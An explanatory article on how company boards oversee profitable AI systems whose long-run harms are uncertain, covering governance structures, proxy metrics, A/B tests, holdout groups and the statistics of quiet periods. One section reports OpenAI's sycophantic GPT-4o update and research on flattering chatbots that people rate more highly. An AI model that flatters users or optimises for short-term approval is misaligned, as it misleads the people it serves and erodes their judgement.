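# Board oversight of AI-driven growth: weighing revenue gains against unknown long-run risks

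## What a board decides when a company's AI is making money

Board oversight of AI is how a company's directors supervise the AI systems the company builds, sells or uses. Much of it resembles the oversight of any other product. It gets harder when a system is increasing revenue and nobody can say what harm it may do over several years. The board can leave such a system running, extend it to more customers, restrict it, pay for more testing or withdraw it. Leaving it running is also a choice, because the system continues to serve customers.

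### Directors, management and committees

Shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise a company and to appoint and remove its chief executive, while management, meaning the company's executives, runs it day to day. The corporate law of the US state of Delaware governs many of the largest American companies. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees* places a corporation's business "under the direction of a board of directors". At a large company, a board can do little more than direct. The State of Delaware's official plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions, and assumes that directors rely on subordinates for much of the rest.

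Directors rely on management for most of what they know about an AI system, including how well it sells and how it did in tests. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Under the state's guide, directors are expected to read management's information critically, but they can only assess what is in the papers they receive.

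Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the board's seats makes a quorum and a majority of the directors present carries the vote, so three directors on a seven-member board can make a decision if only four attend. Shareholders can check the board by removing directors, which ordinarily takes a majority of the voting shares and requires no cause, although directors who serve staggered terms usually have more protection.

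Other countries organise the same job differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes corporate governance principles, distinguishes unitary boards, where executives and outside directors sit together, from two-tier systems, where a supervisory board of non-executives (often including employee representatives) oversees a separate board of executives. Under its principles, which cover both systems, the board should guide strategy, budgets and major spending, set how much risk the company will accept, choose and if necessary replace the top executives, and oversee what the company tells the public.

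A full board cannot read everything, so it delegates some of its work to small committees of directors. An audit committee oversees the accounts, internal controls and the outside auditor. A nomination committee looks for new directors and may help choose executives, while another committee handles executive pay. Some companies add a risk committee or give the audit committee responsibility for risk. Delaware law lets a board delegate almost all its powers to a committee, except changing the bylaws and most matters that require a shareholder vote, so a board could authorise two directors to halt a product. Whether a safety committee has that authority depends on the resolution or bylaw that created it, not on its name.

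### Where an AI system comes before the board

*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso), a guide for directors from the law firm Fenwick, argues that boards should oversee AI as they oversee everything else, through strategy, management's performance, legal compliance, risk and public disclosure. The advice is sensible, but it means that a board seldom considers an AI system as a single question. Instead, it makes separate decisions months apart, some of which do not look like decisions about AI safety.

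Directors usually decide strategy early, when there is little evidence about the AI product or its effects. They agree to build the company's growth around the product, or to put AI in front of customers. They then approve a budget, which can narrow their later choices. A company that has signed long contracts for computing capacity or software licences still owes the money if it later pauses the product they were for, so the budget vote also affects how much a pause would cost.

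Management often decides whether to approve a product. The board may see a launch only as a line in the chief executive's report, unless a policy requires the directors' consent for certain systems. In a risk review, directors ask what could go wrong and whether the company is still inside the limits they set. These reviews tend to run on their own calendar, which may not match the launch schedule.

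A listed company must also disclose its results and risks to investors, and writing that disclosure can force directors to take a view on a system they approved long before. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for example, announced a steep rise in sales in its November 2026 filing and also warned that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*.

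### Developers and deployers

An AI developer trains AI models, while an AI deployer uses them in its products or operations. Some companies do both, but a board can examine and change different things in each role.

The AI developer Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, describes an unusual board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders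 together hold 50.1% of the vote on the remaining seats. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director, and the president, his sister Daniela Amodei, chairs the board.

Anthropic's board normally oversees decisions about releasing models but does not make them, according to Sharma (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Before each release, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the company may delay the model, limit access to it or withhold it based on the findings. Under a separate safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plan that follows from it. The board and the trust must both give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that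 other companies' AI already creates much of the risk. A safety and risk committee helps the board with its oversight. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Anthropic describes this structure as novel in its filing, so it is a poor guide to what other developers do. But it shows how much power a developer's board can have if the company's charter allows it. The directors can ask how the company trained a model and what the tests found, and they can dismiss people whose answers are inadequate.

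A deployer's board has less of this. A hypothetical insurer, for example, might license a model from a developer to answer customers' questions and sell them policies. Its directors would not have seen the model being trained and could not inspect its inner workings. They would rely on the contract, the supplier's documents and their own staff's tests, and the supplier might later replace the model with a new version. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections change materially, a right to have faults fixed and, where they can get one, a way out of the contract.

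WilmerHale's *Board Oversight And Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note that summarises a playbook for boards in any industry, recommends starting with an assessment of where the organisation uses AI and what the risks are. This can be hard because departments can buy software without telling the directors. The note cites surveys in which only a minority of boards had adopted a formal framework for governing AI.

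Harm to the insurer's customers would first show in complaints, cancelled policies and disputed claims, which the insurer has and the AI's developer lacks. The developer knows more about the model, and the insurer, as its deployer, knows more about the people it affects, so neither board gets all the relevant information from its own management.

### The scale of the money

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This "run rate" scales a few weeks of sales up to a full year, and it is based on internal data that no outsider has verified. Recorded revenue, which is more reliable, was $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026, about 13 times the $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on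 Wall Street* (2026). Rival OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $50 billion in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

EconoTimes reports that in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and about 250 of them brought at least $10 million. The count suggests how many organisations now spend enough on a single supplier's models for their own directors to take an interest. It covers only one developer and leaves out smaller buyers, so it cannot show what share of companies use AI.

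Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Some of the contracts require the company to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose 47%.

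### What gets counted

The run-rate figure also shows how quickly a company can measure its revenue. Anthropic takes 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions, scales both up to a year, and by 10 November had published the result for 31 October. A company can't use 28 days of data to measure harm that may surface in 2031.

The central difficulty is that revenue is easier to measure and attribute than long-run risk. Revenue is a definite amount that arrives in a particular quarter, while the current directors are serving. Somebody gets credit for it, often in cash, since companies commonly tie executives' pay to measures of performance. The OECD recommends measures that put the long term first, but these are harder to quantify than to write into a pay policy. There is no agreed figure for a long-run risk and no particular quarter to assign it to. There may also be no executive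 to hold responsible, because whoever launched the system may have left by the time the harm appears. An employee who argued for a delay that prevented harm has no disaster to point to as proof.

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, imagines a meeting about whether to delay an AI release. The company has promised customers delivery and reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, and sales wants the release. The chief financial officer can estimate how much revenue a delay would lose that quarter, but the safety team has no figure to support its case.

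None of this shows that the risk is large. A harm that nobody can measure may never occur, and delaying a system that would have helped people can do harm that nobody counts. There is also a reasonable view that responsible governance and rapid growth mostly don't conflict. Joshua Geltzer, a partner at WilmerHale quoted in the firm's note, calls such governance a precondition for rapid growth, not an obstacle to it. Over ten years he may well be right. But Anthropic expects the two to conflict at least some of the time. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. Even a director who fully accepts Geltzer's view still has to vote on a delay when it costs money that quarter and its benefit can only be guessed at.

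### An invented example

Round numbers make the problem easier to handle. The numbers and the insurer they describe are invented.

In this example, the insurer's AI assistant makes a profit of $50 million a year for five years, after running costs, for a total of $250 million. The assistant may also have a hidden defect, which would cause a single loss of $6 billion, discovered in year five. The defect could be that the assistant promises customers cover that their policies do not provide, but the arithmetic is the same for any other fault. The company's equity, meaning the value of its shareholders' stake, is $2 billion.

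The possible loss is therefore 24 times the whole five-year gain and three times what the company is worth. The example gives no probability for the defect because the directors do not have one. It also leaves out that defects vary in severity, that losses are spread over time, and that a dollar in year five is worth somewhat less than a dollar now.

At the end of year four, the directors review the assistant's record, which shows $200 million of profit and no loss. The record would be the same whether or not the assistant had the defect.

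## What revenue and usage figures show, and what they leave out

Alongside the $200 million of profit, the insurer's directors would probably see how many customers used the assistant, how many then bought a policy and how they rated the conversation. These are proxy metrics, which a company measures now to stand in for a later outcome that analysts call the north star metric. For the insurer, that outcome might be the number of customers who still hold a policy in five years and have had no dispute over a claim. Doctors likewise use white-blood-cell counts as a proxy for deaths from AIDS (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023, *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*).

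### When a short-run gain predicts a long-run one

A proxy reliably predicts the later outcome only under certain conditions, which Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) set out with online businesses in mind in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. One is that the change must affect the long-run outcome only through the proxy. This condition would fail if the insurer's assistant sold more policies and also misdescribed them, because a sales count doesn't reflect the misdescription.

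There must also be no unmeasured factor that drives both the proxy and the outcome. People with a lot of free time watch more films and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. A streaming company that compares heavy viewers with light ones will therefore overestimate how much extra viewing helps it keep customers.

The past link between short-term and long-term results must also still hold when the company relies on it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant described how a company can break the link itself. Suppose that in past tests, changes that made people more active after 7 days also made them more active after 60. The company then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it may no longer predict much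 about activity on day 60.

When these conditions fail, the proxy can rise while the outcome falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen to a subscription business. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an app has 900 settled subscribers who open it ten times a week and 100 wavering ones who open it twice. After a redesign, the settled subscribers open it eleven times and the wavering ones once. Total use rises from 9,200 to 10,000 openings a week, or about 9%. If 50 of the wavering subscribers then cancel because of the redesign, the company loses 5% of its customers even though total use rose.

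Tripuraneni and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, give a formula for how good a proxy is:

proxy quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation, across many experiments, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-run outcome. The noise is the variance of the test's measurement error, and the signal is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across experiments. If r is 0.8 and the noise equals the signal, the quality is about 0.57. With ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth and the quality rises to about 0.76. But no number of users can raise it above 0.8, so a larger test can't make up for a poorly chosen metric. Choosing a better metric involves a tradeoff too. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), also from Google, reports that proxies that respond more readily in the short term tend to be worse at detecting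 long-term movements.

### How an A/B test works

Companies usually run an A/B test to find out whether a change caused a gain. The company chooses a metric and assigns users at random to two groups. Group A keeps the existing product and group B gets the new one over the same days, so that a holiday or a rival's price cut affects both. Analysts compare the two averages and estimate how large a difference chance alone could easily produce. If the gain is clearly larger than that, the company usually gives the change to everyone.

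Without group A, the board can't rule out that a rise in revenue had little to do with the AI system. If the insurer's sales rose 10% in the year it launched the assistant but would have risen 8% anyway, the assistant accounts for only two of those ten points.

The workshop's participants said tests typically last between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less. Short tests can still predict later results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of Netflix tests to predict the results at 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual results about 95% of the time, and would never have led Netflix to launch a change that proved clearly harmful at 63 days.

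The 95% figure makes the early prediction look a little better than it is. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect either way, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The early prediction identified 65% of the changes that the 63-day results justified launching. A period of 63 days is also short compared with the insurer's five years.

Sigerson and colleagues report that most participants did not think gains often turn into losses later. Participants thought the published literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. They may well be right about ordinary product changes, but they also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies tend to stop obviously bad tests early, which leaves few long records of failure. The reversals they know of are more common with changes to content quality, games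 that push players hard to spend, and some pricing tests. An AI system that flatters customers or sells to them is more like these cases than like a new page layout.

### Why early results can mislead

The most familiar problem is that novelty can distort early usage figures. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. Early figures can also be too low, when people dislike a redesign until they get used to it.

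Some effects grow over time as users learn or leave. At the music service Pandora, changing the number of adverts could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months. Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. These users put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like enthusiasm in a count of activity, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

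An A/B test, which compares two groups of users, also misses effects on people outside both groups. The writer Gwern wanted to know whether adverts were driving readers away from his website. If a reader who dislikes adverts stops recommending the site, an A/B test doesn't count the people who never hear of it. Gwern instead switched adverts on and off for the whole site in two-day blocks during 2017 and measured total traffic. He estimated that adverts reduced traffic by 9.7%, and had calculated that the advertising income could justify a loss of at most about 3%. This was one small site, and the estimate surprised him, but an insurer's A/B test would also miss the effect of a misled customer warning her friends.

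A company can also raise revenue now in ways that reduce trust later. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, reproduced an internal Google email about bringing forward a "very revenue positive" mobile layout to help meet a quarterly target. The email's writer asked colleagues, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" Each such change may look harmless when tested on its own. In a redacted trial exhibit about advertising prices, Google (2023) worried that advertisers might feel worse about the product as changes accumulated, and called for a way to think about the cumulative effect.

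### What Google learned about its adverts

Google had already found a way to measure this kind of slow damage among its users. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness", the tendency of people who have seen poor adverts to stop clicking on any adverts. If Google shows more adverts, revenue rises immediately because users have more to click on. Blindness then develops over months and reduces the gain. Revenue figures combine the two effects, and the immediate one is usually much bigger and varies with the seasons.

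*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), a summary of the work, explains how the three researchers separated the effects. They kept the same users (strictly, the same browser cookies) in the same groups for months and showed one group the new arrangement of adverts. They then showed both groups identical pages, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the users had learned.

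This comparison could only be made once the test was over, so they added another. Each day they took a new random sample of users who normally saw the old arrangement and showed them the new one for that day only. They then compared this sample with users who had been seeing the new arrangement for weeks. If the one-day users clicked on 100 of every 10,000 adverts, for example, and the long-term users clicked on 90, the long-term users had become 10% less likely to click.

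Across ten changes, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked on caused this shift. In 2011 Google changed its advertising auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advert. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years.

The mobile cut reduced revenue substantially in the short term, but the researchers estimated that its long-term effect would be positive. The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (glinden, 2022) explains that a page with more adverts has to include weaker ones, and that over time people look at adverts less and click on fewer of them. A two-week test would have missed this effect and given Google a reason to keep every advert. The longer method detected it because irritated users changed their clicking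 within about three months, the usual length of a study, and because Google was already counting clicks. It would not have detected a harm that did not affect clicking.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI learned a similar lesson within days of releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

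OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company's later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how that happened. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

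Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested users liked the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

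By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI now says the launch was the wrong decision. It has promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither includes figures from the A/B test. OpenAI admits that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, and it has promised to improve its A/B tests. The test measured whether users liked the model, and they did. The company noticed the problem within a weekend because flattery is easy to spot in a transcript. A fault that takes longer to recognise could have stayed in the product while the ratings remained just as good.

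Experiments suggest that this preference is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which online readers had blamed one side, and then read an AI reply that either supported the side they had blamed or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

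After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than other participants did and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. An A/B test that tracked satisfaction and return visits would have favoured the sycophantic version.

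The researchers measured participants' intentions right after a single conversation and did not follow up to see whether they lost friends. The live experiment also used ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The results are good evidence that users can prefer an AI that makes them less willing to make up after a conflict, but weaker evidence that those users are worse off a year later.

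### Holdout groups

A company can find out what happens a year later by keeping a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay off the new system for a long time. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) reports that platforms such as Facebook use these groups to measure the combined effect of many changes. The paper drew on a Facebook holdout group that had gone without adverts for nine years.

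Some of the clearest reversals on record came from groups like these. Facebook's feed normally demotes clickbait and other low-quality posts. The company switched off much of this filtering for one random group, and after a month its members were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube made the opposite change, demoting videos that it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months, as Sigerson and colleagues report. A board that judged either change on its first few weeks would have misjudged its later effect on usage.

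The main cost is the gain the company gives up on the customers it leaves out. If the insurer kept 2% of its customers off the assistant, and profit fell in proportion, it would forgo about $1 million a year, which is small beside a possible loss of $6 billion. It would also have to maintain the old service, and the holdout customers would miss out on any help the assistant provides. The product also keeps changing during a long test, so by the third year the insurer might be measuring the combined effect of four different models from its supplier.

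A holdout is also a poor way to detect rare harms. Suppose the insurer has a million customers, with 20,000 of them in the holdout, and a serious harm affects one customer in 100,000. About ten customers who use the assistant would suffer it. But even if the assistant played no part in the harm, the insurer should expect only 0.2 cases in the holdout, so finding none there would not show that the assistant was the cause.

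A holdout also cannot reveal a harm that reaches both groups. If fraudsters learned to use the assistant to invent convincing claims, premiums might rise for every customer, including those who had never used it. The comparison would also miss harm to people who are not customers, harm that appears after the holdout ends, and harm that nobody thought to record.

### Revenue as evidence of value

A good objection to this suspicion is that customers pay for what helps them. A company that renews a $10 million contract has watched its staff use the product for a year and could have spent the money elsewhere. Revenue on that scale is harder to fake than a satisfaction score. Google's experience partly supports the objection, because its revenue eventually reflected what users thought of its adverts. Users who disliked the adverts clicked on fewer of them, and the researchers estimated that Google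 would do better in the long run by showing less advertising.

The argument is strongest when the person who pays also uses the product, can soon tell whether it works, can easily leave and is the one harmed if it fails. A software company that buys an AI coding tool meets most of these conditions, since its programmers find out within days whether the code runs, though perhaps not whether it is secure. The insurer's customers don't meet them, because they pay now for cover they may need later, and most won't discover what the assistant got wrong until they make a claim.

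Revenue is also a poor guide when somebody other than the user pays. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a trial in which the company hid news results from 1% of its users in eight European countries. Its advertising revenue did not change, but the number of daily users fell by 0.8%. Google had an interest in showing that news is worth little to it, but even by its own figures, some people missed the news enough to visit less often.

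A board should give considerable weight to renewals by informed business customers, and much less to first-year sales to people who can't yet judge the product. A developer's revenue total may include both.

### What a board paper should contain

A board paper that reports a revenue gain from AI should compare the revenue with that of a group that did not have the system. It should also give the dates, the number of users, the range of uncertainty and the running costs. If there was no comparison group, management should say so beside the revenue figure, because revenue might have risen anyway.

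The paper should also name the long-run outcome that the metric stands in for and report how well the metric has predicted it in the past. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used 123 of its past tests to compare several rules for launching changes, and then adopted a new metric. Few deployers have that many past tests, but a company that has never checked its metric can at least say so in the paper.

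Reports to the board should break averages down by customer group, since the app in the earlier example looked healthy until someone counted the wavering subscribers. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a way to score a proxy's reliability and find the groups of users for whom it fails. Reports should also show new customers and customers who left separately. When measures disagree, such as when sales rise but renewals fall, directors should see both. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends weighting the two according to how they moved together in past experiments. This is better than letting management choose the more flattering measure, but it requires data from such experiments.

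OpenAI's launch suggests that a company's paper should also quote the misgivings of the people who tested the system and name whoever decided to go ahead anyway, since companies could easily leave these out. A developer's paper should also describe what changed in training. A deployer's paper should identify the model version the deployer tested and report whether the supplier has since replaced it.

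Finally, the paper should list the harms that the test could not have detected, and what the company is doing to look for them. The insurer's list would start with the possibility that the assistant promises cover that the policies do not provide. Management can check for this without waiting five years for the claims, by having staff read a random sample of 500 conversations and compare what the assistant told customers with what their policies cover.

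## Risks that appear only with time

The insurer's staff can check 500 conversations for false promises of cover because they know what to look for. Other harms are harder to check for. The directors may not know how likely these harms are, or may never have thought of them, and some will take years to appear.

### Known odds, unknown odds and missing outcomes

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. One of his examples of risk was champagne making. The maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows that a fairly steady share will, so can treat breakage as an ordinary cost. The insurer's assistant may have similarly predictable faults. If it misquotes 12 premiums in every 10,000 conversations, month after month, the company can budget for the refunds.

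A lawsuit over a promise in the assistant's output would be a case of uncertainty. The directors know the company could win, lose or settle, but if there are few similar cases to count, any percentage their lawyers give them is a judgement. It may be a good judgement, but it doesn't deserve the confidence they place in the misquotation rate.

Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers cannot agree on probabilities or cannot list the possible outcomes. Suppose an AI developer's board asks whether years of daily conversation with a chatbot will make teenagers lonelier. One adviser expects the chatbot to keep them company, another expects it to replace their friends, and the two disagree about what would count as evidence. Averaging their estimates would give the board a number that neither adviser believes.

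Unforeseen risks are easier to illustrate with past cases. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had created a public nuisance, and he compared its platforms' effect on children to pollution from a factory. Public nuisance claims have traditionally concerned things like blocked roads and polluted waterways, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Few directors of social-media companies had probably listed such a ruling as a risk in 2012.

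Companies often record all their risks in one register and score each from one to five. The scores don't show which risks were measured, such as an error rate, and which were guessed, such as a product's long-term effects on teenagers. A column saying where each score came from would help.

### Why a harm can be late

Latent harm is harm that has already happened or is building up but that no one has yet discovered. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer in March that her policy covers flooding, the harm dates from March, though she may not find out until her kitchen floods four years later. The transcript exists all that time, so the insurer can find the mistake by checking it.

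When harm accumulates slowly, there is little of it to find early on. Google's users took months to become blind to adverts, after seeing many poor ones. Similarly, an insurer's assistant that steered customers towards slightly more cover than they needed might cost each of them only a few dollars per renewal. The insurer would have to follow the same customers for years and compare them with a holdout group to measure the total effect.

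A rare failure may not have happened yet. If one conversation in a million goes disastrously wrong, a pilot of 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of including one. Once the assistant handles a million conversations a month, the insurer should expect about one disaster a month. Fast growth therefore makes the first failure happen sooner, and by then the company's results may depend so heavily on the product that nobody wants to hear about it.

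The system or its setting can also change after the board approves it. A supplier may replace the model, fraudsters may learn how to use it, or customers may start asking it about things it was never meant to handle. Children had used Meta's platforms for years before the company added AI chatbots to them. Reuters reported in 2025 that company documents showed the chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent such conversations with children in the state. Even a careful safety review of Instagram could not have covered the chatbots if it was done before they were added.

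A company can choose a suitable check if it knows which of these risks it is worried about. It can search for latent harm now, but it has to track harm that builds up slowly. To detect rare events, it needs many more trials, or tests that deliberately provoke a failure. If the system changes, the company needs to test it again.

### What a quiet period proves

Management may tell the board that an AI system has run for a year without a serious failure. There is a standard way to calculate what this proves. Suppose the system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that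 a clean record leaves open:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n.

| Clean record | Failure rates it excludes |
|---|---|
| 12 months | above about 22% a month |
| 60 months | above about 4.9% a month |
| 500 conversations | above about 0.6% per conversation |
| 1,000 test runs | above about 0.3% per run |
| 1,000,000 conversations | above about 0.0003% per conversation |

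Twelve months without a serious failure are weak evidence that the monthly risk is low. A system with a 5% chance of a serious failure each month has a 54% chance of getting through its first year without one, but a 95% chance of at least one within five years. To rule out even a 1% monthly chance with 95% confidence, the board would need to see almost 25 years without a failure.

A thousand clean test runs are reassuring about common faults, but they can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.3%. If the assistant holds a million conversations a year, that rate would mean almost 3,000 bad ones. The 0.3% is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

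The calculation also sets the ceiling on the failure rate too low if the trials are not independent. A model tends to make the same mistake when it gets the same question. Suppose a supplier reports 1,000 clean runs, but these are 50 questions asked 20 times each in slightly different words. If the wording makes no difference to the result, the supplier has in effect run only 50 trials, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to about 5.8%. The questions must also resemble those customers ask, and someone must be able to recognise a failure. If the insurer's reviewers notice only half of the false promises, 500 apparently clean conversations rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%.

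A million conversations without a problem are strong evidence that random faults in individual conversations are rare, but much weaker evidence that the assistant lacks the hidden $6 billion defect in the invented example. Every conversation uses the same assistant, which either has the defect or doesn't, so for this purpose the insurer has run only one trial and doesn't yet know the result.

### When a quiet year is no evidence

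Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet period should change a director's mind. Let d be the chance she gave the defect beforehand, and q the chance of a quiet period if the defect exists. Assume that a sound system would certainly stay quiet. After a quiet period, the chance of a defect is:

d × q ÷ (d × q + 1 − d)

Suppose she began with an illustrative 10% chance that the assistant was defective. If the harm always takes five years to surface, a defective assistant is certain to have a quiet first year, so q is 1. The formula gives 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), which is still 10%. She would see a quiet year whether or not the defect existed, so it is no evidence either way. The same is true of years two, three and four.

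The answer changes if the harm could surface earlier. If a defect is equally likely to come to light in any of the five years, one defective assistant in five would still have shown no problem after four years. Then q is 0.2, and the chance of a defect falls from 10% to about 2%. If the director thinks the two timings equally likely, q is 0.6 and the chance falls to about 6%. In that case, four good years are some evidence against a defect, but much weaker evidence than they may seem to someone who has experienced them.

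Directors can usefully ask management what signs the company would expect to have seen by now if the system were causing long-run harm. If the answer is "none yet", the lack of problems so far should not count as evidence against such harm. It may still be evidence against faults that would have led to complaints in the first month.

Searching for a harm can also reveal it sooner than waiting for it to appear. Suppose the defect makes the assistant promise non-existent cover in 2% of conversations. If reviewers who can recognise such a promise read 500 random conversations, they have less than one chance in 20,000 of missing every case. Finding none would all but rule out a defect this common after perhaps a week's work, while four years of profitable trading might give the directors no evidence either way. If the false promise occurs in only one conversation in 10,000, however, a sample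 of 500 would miss it about 95% of the time. The insurer would then do better to ask the assistant directly about the clauses that customers most often misunderstand.

### How long social media took to reach a verdict

Social-media companies use AI to recommend what each user sees next, and these systems were profitable long before any court ruled on their effects. Facebook earned $1 billion in 2011, according to its share-offering filing, and listed its shares in May 2012. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. Twenty-nine states sued the company in 2023 (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The first verdicts came in March 2026, almost 14 years after the listing.

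A jury heard New Mexico's case against Meta from 2 February to 24 March, and a judge sitting alone heard it in May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury found that Meta had broken consumer protection law by misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users, and set penalties of $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million for public nuisance.

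A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided the first case brought by an individual, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta, and the damages came to $6 million, half of it punitive.

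Both companies are contesting this verdict. In June, the trial judge refused to set it aside or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta has said it will also appeal in New Mexico. It says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

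Most of the other cases are still pending, but Meta has settled nearly all the states' lawsuits against it without a ruling on harm. On 26 August, during a federal trial in California, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years and to limit how minors use its platforms. It denied the allegations (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* puts the total for Meta's state settlements at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. It also reports that a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in October, but that case was about data privacy.

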